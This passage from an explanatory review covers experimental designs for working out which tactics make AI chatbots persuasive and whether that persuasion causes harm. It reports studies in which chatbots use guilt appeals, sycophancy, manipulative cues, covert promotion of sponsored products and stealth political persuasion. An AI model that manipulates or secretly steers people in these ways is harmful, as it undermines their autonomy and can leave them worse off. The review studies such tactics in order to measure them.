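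The US correlation between personalization and persuasion supports the prediction that, in similar conversations, more responsive replies will tend to go with larger changes in preference. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer stopped the AI from responding to people's arguments. The Polish experiment tested roughly that by telling the AI to give every participant generic reasons and not to adapt to their reactions. The gap between the two AIs fell by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

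The two results are compatible, because they come from different elections and personalization was not strongly correlated with persuasion in Canada or Poland. Lin and colleagues accept that the US correlation may not be causal. The Polish experiment also didn't establish that personalization is useless. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 2.9, so the ban could have removed more than half of the persuasive effect.

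The paper's supplement also contains a mediation analysis of how long the US effect lasted. The researchers contacted 1,936 participants again after an average of 41 days. They treated the preference people gave right after the conversation, rather than a tactic, as the mediator between the AI they talked to and their later preference. They estimate that 34% of the initial change remained and that the indirect effect was 0.82 points.

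The first step of this analysis is randomized, but the second compares people whose preferences moved by different amounts. Lin and colleagues argue that confounding is very unlikely because the first two ratings were only about eight minutes apart. Measurement error could still make the result misleading. Suppose the conversation affects nobody and each rating is a person's settled opinion plus a little random error. A regression of the third rating on the second, adjusting for the first, would still give a coefficient of nearly one half, because the second rating carries extra information about the settled opinion. The researchers' simulations leave out such error in the first two ratings.

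The randomized comparison avoids the problem. At follow-up, the difference in preference between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups was 26% of its original size, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### What else disappears with the facts

A model that cannot use facts may also become vaguer, less confident or less willing to argue. Another referee called the wording of the ban "extremely lobotomizing" and asked to see what the AI had written. In one example Lin and colleagues supplied, the AI compares Mark Carney to a captain steering through rough waters and then to a skilled gardener. The reply is fluent but makes very few claims that a reader could agree or disagree with.

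The instructions differed in several ways at once. The ordinary version told the AI to address people's concerns and counter their arguments. The restricted version left this out and prohibited critical thinking and counterevidence. According to ratings by two language models, the AI used far less evidence with the restricted version, but it also did less to anticipate objections and prompt people to think. It told more stories, built more rapport and tried harder to stir up enthusiasm. In Canada, its messages also scored 4.7 points lower for accuracy on a 100-point scale.

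One result from Poland suggests that the restricted AI may have put people off. When it argued for Nawrocki without facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. A lack of good reasons should have left them where they were, so the AI's empty praise might have irritated them. Some of the shift may be a statistical artefact, because people who start near the end of a scale have more room to move towards the middle than away from it.

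The ban on personalization helps test whether a stern prohibition alone made the AI less persuasive. It used the same emphatic capital letters and the same announcement that the AI was taking part in a research study, so if the wording were responsible, the two bans should have had similar effects. The ban on facts reduced the gap by 6.2 points more, with an interval of about 2.3 to 10.0, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the result. This comparison doesn't rule out vagueness as an explanation, since reasons that aren't personalized can still be specific. To test that, researchers could add a condition that allows precise descriptions of a candidate's plans but no supporting evidence, or one that allows evidence but no rebuttals.

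An incomplete ban causes the opposite error. Acharya and colleagues show that if some people still get the ingredient, the eliminated effect will generally be too small, provided that the exclusion restriction holds and the ban never increases anyone's exposure to the ingredient. The Canadian ban may have been incomplete. The accuracy analysis covers 2,978 messages written under the ordinary instructions and about 1,500 written under the ban, although the two groups were almost the same size. If the missing messages were those with nothing to check, about half of the restricted AI's messages still contained a checkable claim.

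The experiments therefore give good evidence that an AI arguing from facts persuades voters better than one limited to imagery and warmth. But the facts came with reasoning and rebuttals, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from the facts themselves.

### Ingredients that stand in for each other

Banning an ingredient can give a misleading impression of its importance, even when the ban removes it completely. Suppose a chatbot uses both facts and stories, and either one alone persuades people almost as much as both together. The first row below gives the average opinion change, in points, for each combination. In the second row, each ingredient does little without the other.

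| | Both | Facts only | Stories only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Complements | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If facts and stories are substitutes, banning either one reduces the effect from 10 points to 8, a loss of 20%. Banning both removes the whole effect, so a researcher who added the two 20% losses would be wrong to attribute the other 60% to something else. If they are complements, each ban removes 80%, so the losses add up to 160%.

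For two ingredients, the general rule is:

sum of the two losses = loss from banning both + interaction

interaction = (both) − (facts only) − (stories only) + (neither)

The interaction is −6 for the substitutes, which gives losses that total 4 points, and +6 for the complements, which gives losses that total 16. The shares add up to 100% only when the interaction is zero. A fixed rule can force them to add up, for instance by averaging what each ingredient adds when it comes first and when it comes second. That would give facts and stories 50% each in both rows, and hide the difference between a chatbot that would be barely less persuasive without one ingredient and one that would be nearly useless without it.

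In the Polish experiment, for example, banning facts removed 78% of the gap, banning personalization removed 16%, and leaving out the detailed advice on how to persuade removed 18%, though the last two effects could be zero. These shares add up to 112%, even though the list leaves out most of what the AI did. They don't have to total 100%, because each one measures the effect of a single change to an otherwise normal AI.

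A chatbot can also replace a banned ingredient with another one. Suppose that facts always add 6 points and a story always adds 4, and that the ordinary chatbot gives everyone facts but tells a story in only half of its conversations. It moves opinion by 8 points on average. If a ban on facts makes it tell a story in every conversation, it still moves opinion by 4 points. The ban has removed 4 points, although the facts were contributing 6. The 4-point drop is the right figure for a developer considering that ban, but it understates what the facts contributed to the original conversations.

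Researchers can distinguish these cases by running all four combinations and checking how often each ingredient appears in each one. The number of combinations doubles with every extra ingredient, so ten ingredients would need 1,024 groups. Researchers therefore have to choose a few ingredients they have reason to suspect.

### Adding one ingredient at a time

Some experiments add an ingredient to a plain version, which can separate behaviours that normally occur together. A sycophantic chatbot, for example, praises the user's opinion and gives only the facts that support it. Frantzi and colleagues could not learn much about sycophancy from their transcripts because almost every transcript contained it. A team that built one chatbot with the praise, one with the one-sided facts, one with both and one with neither could estimate the effect of each behaviour.

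*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in two studies of controversial US political issues. It tested two popular explanations of persuasion. One is that messages work better when customized to the recipient. The other is that people change their minds when an interaction makes them think an issue through, which psychologists call elaboration. Neither customized messages nor interactive ones that encouraged elaboration were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This fits the Polish result for personalization and is further reason to doubt that the US correlation was causal.

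*Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) varied emotional language and pictures in an experiment on charitable giving. The 344 participants first saw a happy AI-generated picture related to animal welfare, a distressing one, or no picture. They then talked to a chatbot that asked for donations to an animal charity in either optimistic or pessimistic language, and finally decided how much to give in an imaginary donation. This made six combinations of picture and language, with about 57 people in each if the groups were equal.

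People trusted the optimistic chatbot more, felt closer to it, and thought it more competent and benevolent, but they didn't donate more. People who saw no picture donated more than those who saw one, and felt more empathy in the situation. Participants saw the picture before they typed anything the chatbot could react to, which makes its effect easier to isolate. But the picture may have changed their mood and therefore the conversation, and its effect on donations includes any such change.

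Genç and colleagues also found that people who thought the chatbot competent tended to give more. The randomized comparison found no increase in donations from optimism, but a mediation analysis would suggest that optimism raises them by making the chatbot seem competent. Pessimism may have had another advantage that cancelled this gain, such as making people feel guilty, or generous people may think better of a chatbot that asks them for money. The experiment varied the chatbot's language but not how competent people thought it was, so its results fit either explanation.

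## Randomizing the tactic itself

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity in Genç and colleagues' results by assigning the mediator as well as the condition. In a persuasion study, they would randomize whether the chatbot appeals to guilt, instead of giving it instructions and observing whether it does so.

*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) describes four ways of doing this and shows what each can establish about the natural indirect effect, the part of the total effect that runs through the tactic.

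### The parallel design

In the parallel design, researchers randomly assign half of the participants to each of two simultaneous experiments. In the first, they randomize only the condition, such as a manipulative or a plain chatbot, and record whether the chatbot appeals to guilt. In the second, they randomize both the condition and the guilt appeal.

The design requires that imposing the tactic has no effect of its own, so an imposed guilt appeal must work just as an unprompted one would. Imai and colleagues write that the importance of this assumption "cannot be overstated", because without it the second experiment provides no information about how the tactic works in the first.

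They give an example where the assumption is fairly believable. Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to change activity in part of the brain while people decided whether to accept unfair offers of money. Everyone wore the same apparatus, and nobody could tell whether it was stimulating them. Chatbot users can't see that researchers chose a reply either, but they may notice if it doesn't fit the conversation.

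The second experiment gives every controlled direct effect, but it only narrows the range for the natural indirect effect, unless guilt has the same effect on each person whichever chatbot uses it:

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

If this holds, researchers can get the natural indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect found in the second experiment from the total effect found in the first. But it has to hold for every individual, and the data can only show whether it holds on average. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which it holds on average but not for any individual. The subtraction gives an indirect effect of 0, but the true value is 1, the largest possible for a yes-or-no outcome.

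Some mediators are hard to set directly. In the second experiment of the parallel encouragement design, researchers therefore randomize whether to encourage the mediator, discourage it, or do neither. To make people anxious, researchers might ask them to write about a frightening event. With a chatbot, they might add a line to its instructions. The design assumes that this push affects the outcome only through the mediator, which is more plausible for a gentle push than for strict control. It also assumes that the push never moves the mediator in the wrong direction. This assumption could fail if writing about a frightening event calms some people.

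Imai and colleagues compared the designs on a simulated population based on a real experiment about immigration. Of the people who read a negative news story with a picture of a Latino man, 60% were anxious and 82% opposed immigration, compared with 33% and 64% of those who read other versions. The table shows what each design could establish, even with unlimited data, about how much the story increased opposition by making people anxious.

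| Design | True indirect effect | Range the data would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Only the story randomized | 30.1 points | −17.5 to 82.5 |
| Parallel | 30.1 points | 9.0 to 69.3 |
| Parallel encouragement | 30.1 points | 2.6 to 71.8 |
| Parallel encouragement, only people whom a push can move | 39.2 points | 8.9 to 68.6 |

The parallel design shows that anxiety increased opposition, which randomizing the story alone could not show, but the range is still 60 points wide. When Imai and colleagues calculated the indirect effect with the other versions of the story held fixed, they couldn't determine whether it was positive or negative, even with the parallel design.

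### The crossover design

In the crossover design, researchers try to observe Y(1, M(0)) directly. Each person goes through both conditions, in random order. Researchers record the mediator and the outcome in the first period, then switch the person to the other condition and set the mediator to the value they recorded. For example, someone who starts with the plain chatbot next talks to the manipulative one, which uses only as much guilt as the plain one did.

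The average outcome of these second conversations estimates the average of Y(1, M(0)). Subtracting this estimate from the average outcome for people who met the manipulative chatbot first gives the natural indirect effect. Researchers must assume that setting the tactic has no effect of its own. They must also assume that nothing carries over from the first period to the second and that people would respond the same way in both periods. These assumptions need to hold only on average. Without them, according to Imai and colleagues, the second period adds no relevant information.

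The design works best when the first period does not affect the second. Imai and colleagues suggest using it to study racial discrimination in hiring. Researchers would send real résumés from Black applicants to some employers, and copies with the same qualifications but white-sounding names to others. No employer would see the same résumé twice.

A person whose mind has already changed is a much harder case. Suppose a user starts at 50 on a 100-point scale. The manipulative chatbot would move them to 64, or to 60 if it used only as much guilt as the plain one, so the true indirect effect is 4 points. If the user talks to the plain chatbot first, they move from 50 to 58. The manipulative chatbot, limited to the plain one's level of guilt, then moves them to 66. The design therefore estimates the indirect effect as 64 − 66 = −2 points.

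Researchers can check for carry-over by giving a random group of users the plain chatbot, with no change to the tactic, in their second conversation. If these users end up with different beliefs from people who used the plain chatbot in their first conversation, something probably carried over. A longer gap between conversations may not prevent this. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. Researchers could change the subject instead, but the plain chatbot might have used more or less guilt when discussing the minimum wage than it did when discussing wood-burning stoves.

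In the second period of the crossover encouragement design, researchers encourage a random group of people to return to their first-period value of the mediator, rather than setting it directly, and leave the rest alone. This identifies the average indirect effect for "pliable" people, whose mediator would return to its earlier value only if they were encouraged. The design assumes that encouragement works only through the mediator, that it never has the opposite effect, and that nothing carries over from the first period to the second. Comparing people who weren't encouraged with those in the first period partly tests for carry-over, but a persuasive first conversation would still be a problem because its effect could last into the second period.

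### Tossing a coin at every turn

All four designs treat the tactic as something that happens once. In a conversation, a guilt appeal can come at any turn, and its effect may depend on what the user has just said. Fresh and Shin suggest moving the randomization inside the conversation, so that chance decides which message comes next. For a guilt appeal, each turn could work like this:

1. The system saves the conversation so far and checks whether the turn is eligible for randomization.
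2. From that same context, the model drafts one reply with a guilt appeal and one without.
3. A separate judge confirms that the drafts differ as intended.
4. The computer tosses a coin with a known probability to choose between them.
5. The user sees the chosen reply, and the system stores both drafts, the probability and the result.

The user's stubbornness can affect both drafts, but a coin flip decides which one is sent, regardless of how stubborn the user is. Researchers could choose to use guilt more often after an objection, which would make the probability of using it depend on stubbornness. They would still know that probability exactly, whereas resampling an old transcript only estimates it.

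Fresh and Shin warn that it is still a strong assumption that the recorded history removes all confounding. That seems too cautious when a coin flip decides whether the model uses the tactic. If the probability of using it is always one half, researchers don't need to adjust for the history. If the probability varies, they need to adjust only for the probability they used. The history still matters for interpreting the result, because the same words can mean different things at different points in a conversation. In Fresh and Shin's example, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and patronizing after a string of dismissive replies.

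Much of what is needed to randomize tactics already exists. Hackenburg and colleagues' reply-selection system drafted at least 12 candidate replies at every turn in their second study and 20 in their third, all from the same prompt. Researchers could sort such candidates by tactic and choose between them at random instead of with a reward model.

The candidates would need to include both kinds of reply. If each candidate independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a manipulative cue, the rate in the DeepMind study when the model was not instructed to manipulate, at least one cue would appear in 67% of sets of 12 and 84% of sets of 20. A particular cue, such as a guilt appeal, would appear in fewer sets. Asking the model for a guilt appeal would avoid this problem, but may produce appeals it would never have made on its own.

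### What a micro-randomized trial estimates

Health researchers have used similar trials to test phone apps for about a decade. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues presented the design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* as a way to develop apps that offer help at the right moment. The app randomizes each decision about whether to send a message, so one person may be randomized hundreds of times.

Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, define the effect that these trials estimate. In the notation of a chatbot study, let A be 1 at a turn with a guilt appeal and 0 at a turn without one:

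effect at turn t = E[Y(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 1, later tosses) − Y(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 0, later tosses) | eligible at t, S]

Only the tactic at turn t is changed, while coin flips determine the earlier and later tactics as usual. S is the aspect of the user's state at turn t that interests the researchers, such as whether the user has just objected. Leaving S out gives the average effect over everyone who was eligible. Statisticians call the effect of changing the tactic at turn t a causal excursion effect, because the change is a brief departure from the trial's own routine.

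The effect depends on that routine. Suppose a conversation has two turns. One guilt appeal moves belief by 3 points, but a second one annoys people and moves it back by 1. The effect of an appeal at the second turn then depends on how often the coin produced one at the first:

| Probability of an appeal at the first turn | Effect of an appeal at the second turn |
|---|---|
| 10% | +2.6 points |
| 50% | +1.0 points |
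| 90% | −0.6 points |

All three answers are correct, which is why Boruvka and colleagues recommend always reporting the treatment probabilities alongside the effect.

### The weighted estimator

The simplest estimate uses inverse-probability weighting. If p is the probability of an appeal at a given turn, the effect is the average over eligible users of:

A × Y / p − (1 − A) × Y / (1 − p)

This is right on average but can be very noisy. Boruvka and colleagues reduce the noise by also predicting the outcome from the history. They choose the effect β, along with the coefficients of the prediction, to minimize:

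Σ W × [Y − prediction from history − (A − p̃) × β]²

The weight W is p̃/p if the reply contained the tactic and (1 − p̃)/(1 − p) if it didn't. Researchers choose the reference probability p̃, for instance the overall share of eligible turns with an appeal, but p̃ may depend on the history only through S. Subtracting p̃ from A, called centring, keeps the estimate of β correct in large samples even if the prediction from the history is badly wrong. This is useful because nobody knows how to model a whole conversation accurately. If p is the same at every turn, researchers can set p̃ equal to p, which makes every weight 1.

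The weights matter when the probability of an appeal varies between users. Suppose half the users have just objected, and a guilt appeal moves them by −2 points but moves the others by +6, so the average effect is +2. Randomization assigns the appeal to 50% of objectors and 10% of the others. An ordinary regression that adjusts for the objection estimates an effect of 0.1 points, because it gives more weight to the group in which the appeal varied more. With the weights, both groups count equally and the estimate is +2.

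Boruvka and colleagues found a similar error in simulations with 30 people, 30 occasions each, and a true effect of −0.20. When the effect varied strongly with the person's state, two standard methods gave estimates averaging −0.10, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 78% and 57% of the time. The weighted and centred method gave estimates averaging −0.20, and its intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time.

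### Eligible turns, carry-over and the user's state

Some turns should not be randomized. HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to move more, does not send suggestions to people who are driving, since these could distract them, or to people who are already walking. A chatbot study might exclude turns where the user is in distress or has just said goodbye, or where a guilt appeal would make no sense. The system has to decide whether a turn is eligible before randomizing it. If researchers discarded turns afterwards because the appeal had gone badly, they would bring back the confounding that randomization had removed.

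Eligibility can depend on earlier tactics. If guilt drives some users away, those who remain at the eighth turn will be unusually patient. The comparison at that turn is still fair, because random assignment divides these patient users between the groups. But if an appeal seems to work better at the eighth turn than at the second, the difference may only reflect a change in which users remain.

A turn-level trial includes carry-over, which undermines a crossover design, in the effect it measures. An appeal at the second turn may provoke an objection, change what the chatbot writes next and end the conversation early, and the appeal's measured effect includes all of these consequences. Researchers who want the effect of a whole sequence, such as appealing to guilt two turns in a row, can use a marginal structural model with weights based on the known randomization probabilities.

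Trials of phone apps usually measure the outcome soon after each message. *Personalizing digital mental health*, an analysis of a trial of therapeutic text messages, measured mood three hours later. Most persuasion studies collect only one final rating. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends the method to such long-term outcomes, but each person then supplies one result instead of dozens. Asking users to rate their belief after every reply would supply more results, but it would interrupt the conversation and might make them defend their earlier answers.

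A major reason to randomize a tactic at each turn is that its effect can vary with the user's state. The DeepMind transcripts could not show whether guilt appeals put people off or whether the model used them on people who were already resisting. A turn-level trial could estimate the effect of guilt appeals separately for users who had just objected and users who had not. Comparing the estimates would show which group guilt appeals work better on, but not whether objecting causes the difference, because the trial doesn't randomize who objects.

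### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have randomized a persuasive chatbot's tactics turn by turn with real people. Persuasion experiments still assign one strategy to the whole conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares eight strategies this way, including one in which the model chooses its own techniques as the conversation develops.

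Some studies repeatedly randomize the messages people receive, but not within a persuasive conversation. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomly assigned one of five systems to write each person's motivational message each day. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a trial protocol, comes closer to randomizing a tactic. At every mealtime, the app would randomly choose a reminder that stresses what the user could lose, one about how consistently they have logged meals, or a neutral one. The outcome is whether the person logs a meal within two hours.

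*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse et al., 2026) shows that repeated randomization is practical with conversational AI. In the trial, 25 psychotherapy students practised with simulated patients and were randomly assigned one of four review activities after each of the 171 sessions. Students rated the educational value of AI feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks 1.29 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than that of general reflection without feedback.

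The result needs some caution, because students gave ratings after only 91 of the sessions and the activity may have influenced whether they did. The activity was also followed by less use of strong questions in the next practice session, so the immediate and later outcomes conflicted. A persuasion trial could face the same problems if guilt made some users leave before the final rating or changed their minds only until the next day.

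### Changing one feature of a text

Randomly choosing between a reply with a guilt appeal and one without gives a sound estimate of how the two replies' effects differ. It doesn't show that the guilt appeal caused the difference, because the reply with guilt may also be longer, gloomier and less informative. Fresh and Shin call this problem feature bundling, and a larger sample doesn't solve it.

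Fong and Grimmer use the term "latent treatments" for features, such as tone or topic, that researchers can vary only by changing the text and whose effects they want to know. Researchers can isolate the effect of a feature they have measured if the text's unmeasured features either don't affect the outcome or are unrelated to the measured one. Using many different guilt appeals helps with the second condition, because the oddities of any single sentence tend to average out. It doesn't help with features that nearly always accompany guilt, such as a serious tone.

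A further difficulty is that changing the tactic can also change what users infer about other things. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018), point out that calling an imaginary country a democracy also changes where people think it is. Two versions are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything except the feature under study. A guilt appeal might fail this test by making users suspect that a campaign group runs the chatbot. According to Dafoe and colleagues, asking people to ignore such inferences doesn't work. Spelling out the background helps, but mainly with the details that researchers specify, so a study could tell all users who runs the chatbot.

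Language models make it easier to produce closely matched texts. Researchers can ask a model to add a guilt appeal to a draft and leave everything else unchanged. Because the appeal makes the text longer, they could also make a version with a neutral sentence of the same length as the appeal. Comparing all three versions would show whether adding a sentence matters regardless of its content. Every version should go through the rewriting model, because otherwise only the version with the guilt appeal would have the model's style.

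In *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Imai and Nakamura have a language model generate the texts, then save its internal representation of each one, the numbers from which it produces the words. These numbers contain information about tone, topic and other features that nobody labelled. Researchers can use them to adjust for other differences between texts with and without the tactic. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it can't separate the effect of guilt from that of a gloomy tone if the two always occur together.

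### Checking the manipulation

A turn-level trial needs evidence that the drafts differed in the tactic and in little else. Judges who don't know which version they are reading can label a sample of both. If guilt appears in 90% of the drafts that should contain it and 10% of those that shouldn't, random assignment changes exposure by only 80 percentage points. A true effect of 2 points would then be estimated as 1.6. The judges should also compare the drafts' length, accuracy, confidence and number of factual claims.

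Researchers can find side effects that labels miss by showing readers outside the trial one version each and asking who they think runs the chatbot, or how expert it seems. Dafoe and colleagues call such questions placebo tests, because a manipulation that changes only the tactic shouldn't change the answers. Asking the trial's participants these questions before their final rating could draw their attention to the tactic.

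If a draft fails a check, the system should replace it or declare the turn ineligible before the toss. Researchers also need to count guilt appeals at later turns. If the toss rules out a guilt appeal at the third turn, the chatbot may make one at the fourth, much as Stiles and colleagues' interviewers compensated when they had to change their style. The later appeal is an effect of the toss, but it would lead a trial that randomized only one turn to underestimate the effect of guilt appeals.

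### How many people a trial needs

For a single toss with equal odds, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × 7.85 × (residual standard deviation)² / (effect)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual 5% threshold for significance. The residual standard deviation is the spread in final ratings that people's first ratings don't explain. If it is 20 points on a 100-point scale, which is an assumption, detecting an effect of 2 points takes about 1,570 people in each group, or 3,140 in total. Other assumptions change the total considerably:

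| Change to the assumptions | People in total |
|---|---|
| None | 3,140 |
| The standard deviation is 22 points | 3,800 |
| The coin changes exposure to guilt by only 80 percentage points | 4,910 |
| Only 40% of people reach an eligible turn | 7,850 |
| The effect is 1 point | 12,560 |
| The aim is to detect a 2-point difference in effect between two equal groups, such as objectors and others | 12,560 |

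The second row uses roughly the spread in belief changes that Shen and colleagues found after everyday advice. All these totals are well below the 76,977 participations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so the required sample size alone doesn't explain why nobody has run such a trial.

Randomizing guilt appeals at each turn, instead of once per conversation, can reduce or increase the number of people a trial needs. Suppose a conversation has five eligible turns and the effects of the appeals add up. If each appeal moves belief by 2 points, about 630 people are enough to estimate the average effect of an appeal, because each person provides five randomized turns. But if all five together move belief by 2 points, each contributes only 0.4, and the trial needs about 15,700 people. Comparing conversations that have five appeals with conversations that have none would then need only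 3,140. Researchers who only want to know whether guilt appeals matter should therefore assign them to whole conversations first, and randomize by turn when they need to know at which points in a conversation the appeals have an effect.

### What random timing cannot show

A turn-level trial doesn't estimate the natural indirect effect, because that effect depends on which users each chatbot would normally target with guilt appeals, and the trial assigns the appeals at random. Researchers could combine the trial with ordinary transcripts by multiplying the effect of a guilt appeal in each kind of situation by the number of extra appeals the manipulative chatbot makes there. This estimate would be correct only if they had measured every feature of the situation that affects both whether the chatbot makes a guilt appeal and how well the appeal works.

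Random timing can also hide what a skilled persuader would achieve. Suppose a guilt appeal adds 6 points at the quarter of turns where the user has just admitted to a doubt, and subtracts 2 points at the rest. The average effect of an appeal at a random turn is zero, but a persuader who waited for the right moment would gain 6 points. Researchers could detect this if they recorded when users admitted to doubts and analysed those turns separately.

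Planned sequences of tactics are even harder to test. A persuader may spend three turns building trust, appeal to guilt at the fourth and offer relief at the fifth. Randomizing between two options at each of five turns gives 32 possible sequences, so a trial with 3,140 people would produce each one only about 98 times.

Researchers can get closer to natural timing by randomizing only the turns where the model drafts a guilt appeal without being asked. A coin flip would determine whether they send that draft or replace it with a reply from the same context that doesn't use guilt. This would estimate the effect of guilt at the moments when that model tends to use it, though a better persuader might use it at different moments.

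## From changed beliefs to harm: what valid evidence would require

A trial that randomized guilt appeals could show that they change beliefs, but not that they harm anyone. To say that a tactic caused harm, researchers need evidence that it changed a belief, that the new belief changed what the person did, and that this left the person worse off. If a chatbot persuades someone to support a ban on wood-burning stoves, they may only sign a petition, which doesn't harm them. But if they remove the stove that heats their house and can't afford a replacement, the conversation has harmed them.

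Evidence that a tactic changes beliefs, and separate evidence that changed beliefs lead to harm, do not together show that the tactic causes harm, because the two effects may occur in different people. A guilt appeal, for example, might persuade people who would never act on their new beliefs but fail to persuade those who would. The most reliable evidence comes from randomly assigning people to encounter the tactic or not, then measuring harm in those same people.

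### From belief to behaviour

Conversations with AI can change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which 14,779 UK adults talked to models about real petitions. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

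The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies. A strategy that let the model combine techniques raised it by 23.7 points.

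These correlations are very imprecise because there were so few conditions. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. An exploratory analysis gives a better reason not to infer behaviour from belief. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did. Many of the extra signatures may therefore have come from people whose beliefs had hardly changed.

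Experiments involving money have had mixed results. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI or a professional canvasser asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%, compared with a conversation about something else. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), advice from ChatGPT or another person did not change how people split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. The second study involved a larger sum, and its participants talked to an adviser instead of a fundraiser.

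### Stand-ins for harm

Changed behaviour is not necessarily harmful. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Yet when offered a dollar in place of their book, people kept the book about equally often in every condition. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions. That drop is some evidence of regret, though people may have been reacting to the deception rather than the book.

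The behavioural tasks in the Google DeepMind study also do not show harm. Akbulut and colleagues invented the campaign groups that participants could donate their bonus to, and the donation always supported the view the participant held by the end. Someone who donates to a cause they now believe in, or signs a petition for it, has not obviously lost out unless the belief is mistaken or against their interests.

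In the investment task, participants could stake a small bonus on the portfolio they had chosen, and they believed that a replay of past markets would double it, leave it unchanged or halve it. If those outcomes were equally likely, each pound staked would return about £1.17 on average, so a model that persuaded someone to invest would have raised their expected earnings. No replay took place, and the researchers explained this afterwards. The task shows whether people will act on a changed belief when money seems to be at stake, but not whether the model made them poorer.

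Akbulut and colleagues chose such tasks because they could not defend causing real harm in an experiment, citing the Belmont Report, the 1979 US statement of ethical principles for research on people. They hope that small, apparent losses can indicate the risk of larger ones. This is reasonable if the same tactics work when the stakes are higher, but people may think harder before risking their savings than before risking a £1 bonus. People may also be easier to manipulate when they are frightened or desperate, and researchers can't ethically put them in that state. According to King, Google DeepMind is still working out how to study higher-stakes subjects such as deeply held personal beliefs.

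Researchers can study harm without making anyone worse off. They can offer choices where picking the plainly worse option causes only a small loss that they can repay, then tell participants about the attempted influence and ask whether they want to change their choice. A company whose chatbot already makes guilt appeals could also randomly assign some consenting users to a version without them. Nobody would face more manipulation than before, and the company could track harms too serious to cause deliberately in an experiment. But the stronger its evidence that the appeals do harm, the harder it would be to justify leaving them in for the comparison group.

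Field experiments can measure serious outcomes. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomized patients' access to a chatbot and tracked their medical care. Access slightly reduced return visits within two weeks and still affected diagnostic testing three to six months after the intervention. Such outcomes are much closer to harm than belief ratings are, but researchers would still have to establish whether the change in testing was good for the patients.

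### How long the changes last

The longer a belief lasts, the more chances a person has to act on it. In most follow-ups, the effects of AI conversations fade within a few weeks but do not disappear. In their 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the longest follow-up, from the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

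Some changes seem to last longer. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports no detectable fading after two weeks among 400 people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports an effect on moral judgements after two weeks, but in only about 50 people. The table orders the larger studies by follow-up delay, including Lin and colleagues' US election experiment and the test of views on social media in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

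| Subject | Delay | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| UK political issues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| US presidential candidates | 41 days | 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
| UK policies, 2026 | 10 months | 14% |

The studies differ in subject, model and measurement, so the table does not give a single rate of forgetting. It also can't show whether beliefs based on guilt fade faster than beliefs based on evidence. Psychologists have found that attitudes people form without much thought tend to be less persistent, which suggests that beliefs based on guilt might fade faster. To find out, researchers would need to follow up with participants in a trial that randomly assigned the persuasion tactic.

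How long a belief must last to do harm depends on the decision. A false belief about a candidate need only last until polling day, and a false sense of urgency need only last until someone has transferred their savings. A false belief about diet may do harm only if someone acts on it for years. The effect on behaviour may also disappear while some attitude change remains. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people in the fundraising experiment another chance to donate about four and a half months later, and neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

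### Persuasion in ordinary use

In most experiments, researchers pay people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion without directing people to the subject. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered US voters used for four weeks before the treatment began. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

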